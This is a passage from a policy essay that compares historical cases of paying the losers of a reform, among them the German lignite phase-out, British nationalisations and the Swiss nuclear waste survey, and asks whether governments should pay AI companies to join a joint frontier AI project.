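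The settlement ended the company's fight with the TVA, which kept the Tennessee network, but it did not stop the company's president, Wendell Willkie, from opposing the administration that had created the TVA. The dispute had made Willkie famous, and in 1940 the Republicans nominated him to run against Franklin Roosevelt, although he had never held elected office. He lost with about 45 percent of the vote.

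### Germany's lignite plants, 2020–24

Germany's Coal Phase-Out Act of 2020 made 2038 the last year for generating electricity from coal. It set compensation at €2.6 billion for RWE, which mines and burns lignite (brown coal) in the Rhineland, and €1.75 billion for LEAG, which does the same in the east. RWE had estimated its loss at about €3.5 billion. Both companies accepted, and in a contract signed in early 2021 they gave up their right to challenge the closures in court or before international arbitrators.

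In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, for no extra compensation. By then carbon permits had become so expensive that its plants might have lost money in the 2030s anyway. The European Commission, which has to approve large state subsidies, cleared RWE's payment in December 2023. In June 2024 it agreed in principle to LEAG's payment, of which up to €550 million would depend on whether the plants would otherwise have stayed profitable.

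RWE accepted Germany's payment, though it considered it too small, but took the Netherlands to an international tribunal for banning coal power from 2030 without compensation. It demanded about €1.4 billion from the Dutch government around the time it signed the German contract, and dropped the case in 2023 after losing in the German courts. The two bans also didn't cost RWE the same, since its Dutch plant had opened only in 2015 and should have had decades of profit ahead.

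The German payments did not satisfy environmental campaigners, who thought 2038 was far too late and objected to paying polluters. In January 2023 thousands of them gathered at Lützerath, a hamlet that police were clearing so that RWE could mine the coal underneath.

### Why opponents gave in

The table sets these cases beside the coal, railway and COMSAT settlements.

| Case | What the losers got | What they did | How long it lasted |
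| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonwealth & Southern, 1939 | $78m | sold after losing in court | still in force |
| British coal, 1947 | bonds and cash, set by a tribunal | gave in before any offer | until 1994 |
| British railways, 1948 | bonds at market price | protested and lost | until the 1990s |
| Consultants, 1948 | salaries and private practice | refused, then joined | disputed in the 1970s |
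| GPs, 1948 | £66m, mostly paid late | refused, then joined | still in force |
| British steel, 1951 | bonds at market price | resisted until resale | two years |
| COMSAT carriers, 1964 | right to buy half the shares | bought, then sold | nine years |
| German lignite, 2021 | €4.35bn | gave up legal claims | still in force |

Opposition did not depend much on how generous the terms were, with the telegraph companies as the main exception. Railway investors protested against a price that was probably too high, while the coal owners gave in before they had seen a price. The GPs rejected an offer, then accepted the same sum within five months.

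Whether an industry was in decline explains the outcomes somewhat better. Coal and lignite were both shrinking, and their owners settled, while steel's owners fought when output was at a record level under the state corporation. But railway investors protested even though the railways were weak too, and doctors joined even though they faced more demand than ever. If decline does matter, payment may be less likely to end opposition to a joint AI project, because frontier AI is growing faster than steel ever did.

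The best single explanation is that opponents stop when they expect to lose. Labour had just won a landslide when the coal owners gave in, and Willkie settled a month after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The doctors faced an Act of Parliament and a date that Bevan refused to move. Only the steel owners could reasonably hope that the next government would rescue them. This fits the formula for a firm's acceptance price, which depends mostly on its chance of blocking the project. Corrigan similarly thinks the BMA's collapse showed that its apparently powerful resistance was feeble once a politician challenged it.

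But these victories were less certain than they can seem in hindsight. In February 1948 a health service without doctors must have looked quite possible, and people call Bevan's victory inevitable partly because the doctors later gave in.

Being able to continue working probably made it easier for opponents to give in. Doctors kept their patients, Commonwealth & Southern kept its business in ten other states, and the lignite companies could run their plants for years. Continued work wasn't enough in steel, where managers and workers kept their jobs but the owners lost their companies. The coal owners, however, cooperated even though they lost their pits.

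Eight cases are far too few to separate four explanations, especially since several were usually true at once. Five of the eight come from a single British government, and the steel owners had seen what happened to coal and the railways first. The losers range from a family doctor with a £3,000 claim to a billion-dollar power company. In most cases the state wanted to keep the business running under new ownership or on new terms. Only Germany paid firms to stop operating, and it gave them up to 18 years to do so.

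The selection of cases is also a problem, because all eight reforms happened. If a government dropped a plan because it couldn't agree a price with the people who stood to lose, that plan would not be in the table. Payment may therefore have been more necessary than it looks from these cases.

### The case against paying

The most common objection from outside the firms is that compensation takes money from taxpayers and gives it to people who are already rich. If the American government paid Larkfield's $135 billion acceptance price, and Larkfield's shares were spread among American households in the same way as other shares, nearly nine-tenths of the money would go to the richest tenth of households. They would receive about $9,000 each on average, and the rest would receive about $135 each. If the cost were split equally, each household would pay roughly $1,000.

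People on the left made this complaint about steel too. When Labour renationalised the industry in the 1960s for about £660 million, the Socialist Party of Great Britain's *The story behind Powell Duffryn* quoted a newspaper report of "jubilation in the City". Hostility to the owners of AI companies is already strong. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that "oligarchs" should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. People who share that view, or who support Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the companies' stock without payment, are unlikely to favour a $135 billion payment.

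A second objection is that the payment would reward firms for doing something dangerous. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If that is roughly right, governments would be paying investors to stop risking other people's lives, whereas the usual rule for pollution makes the polluter pay.

The most notorious example is from Britain, where Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and voted £20 million to the slave owners. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Few people today would say the owners deserved the money. Defenders of the payment argued at the time that Parliament wouldn't have passed abolition without it. AI developers are in a much stronger moral position, since their business is lawful and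 governments have encouraged it, but the example shows that a payment can be politically useful and still go to the wrong people.

The third objection is that paying opponents looks like bribery. This could turn supporters against the project, and there is some evidence from Switzerland that offers of money can do this.

### The Swiss waste study

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. They published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*. Interviewers asked residents whether they would accept the site, then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the village. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance among 305 residents fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent. A second survey,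 of 206 people, found a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

Support in the village fell from about 155 people to about 75. The offers ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 a year for each resident, and the amount made no difference. Interviewers then offered those who had refused more, up to about $8,700, and only one person changed their mind.

Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, explains the result as "crowding out", in which payment under some conditions weakens people's own motivation to do something. On this account, many residents were willing to take the waste because the country had to put it somewhere and their village was suitable. Once they were offered money, they saw taking the waste as a deal instead of a civic duty, and the deal was unattractive. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little support for another possible explanation, that people took the money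 as a sign of danger.

The design has weaknesses. Nobody received any money, so people could refuse and appear principled without giving anything up. The same residents answered both questions, always in the same order, and no comparison group heard the question twice without an offer. Some people might have changed their answer because they were asked again. That seems unlikely to explain a fall of half, but it could explain some of it.

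The village's actual vote is a stronger reason for caution. In 1994, a majority in Wolfenschiessen approved the site after the developer had promised the community compensation, but voters in the wider canton then blocked it. Villagers may have been more comfortable with payments to the community than with cash for themselves, or they may have behaved differently when the money was real.

Investors probably wouldn't react like the surveyed villagers, because people buy shares to make money and an offer of money doesn't insult them. Half of the residents would have accepted the waste without payment, so offering to pay them could destroy a lot of goodwill. Hardly any shareholder would give up 70 percent of a holding for nothing, and a pension fund manager who did so would be failing the pensioners.

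Some people inside the firms are more like the villagers. A researcher who would join the project because she thinks it is right might resent a large bonus that made her look bought. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, could react the same way. The effect could be largest among voters. Those who support the project as a safety measure might think less of it once they learned that it came with $135 billion for shareholders, although nobody seems to have tested this.

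### The case for paying anyway

The Canadian legal scholar Michael Trebilcock gives the fullest reply to these objections in *Dealing with Losers* (2014). He points out that almost every worthwhile reform hurts someone who relied on the old rules, and that moral theories disagree about what the losers deserve. His political argument doesn't depend on settling that. People who stand to lose a lot will organise to stop a reform, while those who would each gain a little mostly won't organise to defend it. Good reforms therefore often fail unless the government softens the losses.

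For a joint project, the argument depends on how much a fight would cost. Suppose Larkfield could delay the project by four years, and each year of delay would cost the public $50 billion. Paying Larkfield $135 billion would then save the public $65 billion, even if all the money went to rich people. If Larkfield could delay the project by only two years, the payment would cost $35 billion more than the delay. So the case for paying is strongest for the firms that can do the most damage, regardless of whether they deserve the money.

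The steel purchase is a problem for this argument, because the owners received the full market price and still welcomed the chance to undo it. But Trebilcock says only that reforms often fail when losers get nothing, and he doesn't claim that compensation is always enough.

Trebilcock also considers ways of softening a loss without cash. A government can delay a reform, introduce it in stages, or exempt people already established under the old rules. Germany used delay, and Bevan's concession to private practice left consultants much of their old income. These methods suit frontier AI badly. Letting existing developers carry on training would defeat the purpose of a monopoly, and a ten-year phase-in would let the race continue during what may be its most dangerous decade. A joint project would therefore depend more on money and contracts than most reforms do.

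People who object to enriching the rich are partly objecting to who gets paid, and governments can pay other people as well. Alongside the €4.35 billion for RWE and LEAG, Germany promised up to €40 billion for the coal regions, and a separate allowance for older miners and power-station workers until they could draw their pensions. The regions had some power, since their state governments had votes in the upper house of parliament, but most of the money went to places that were losing jobs, not to shareholders.
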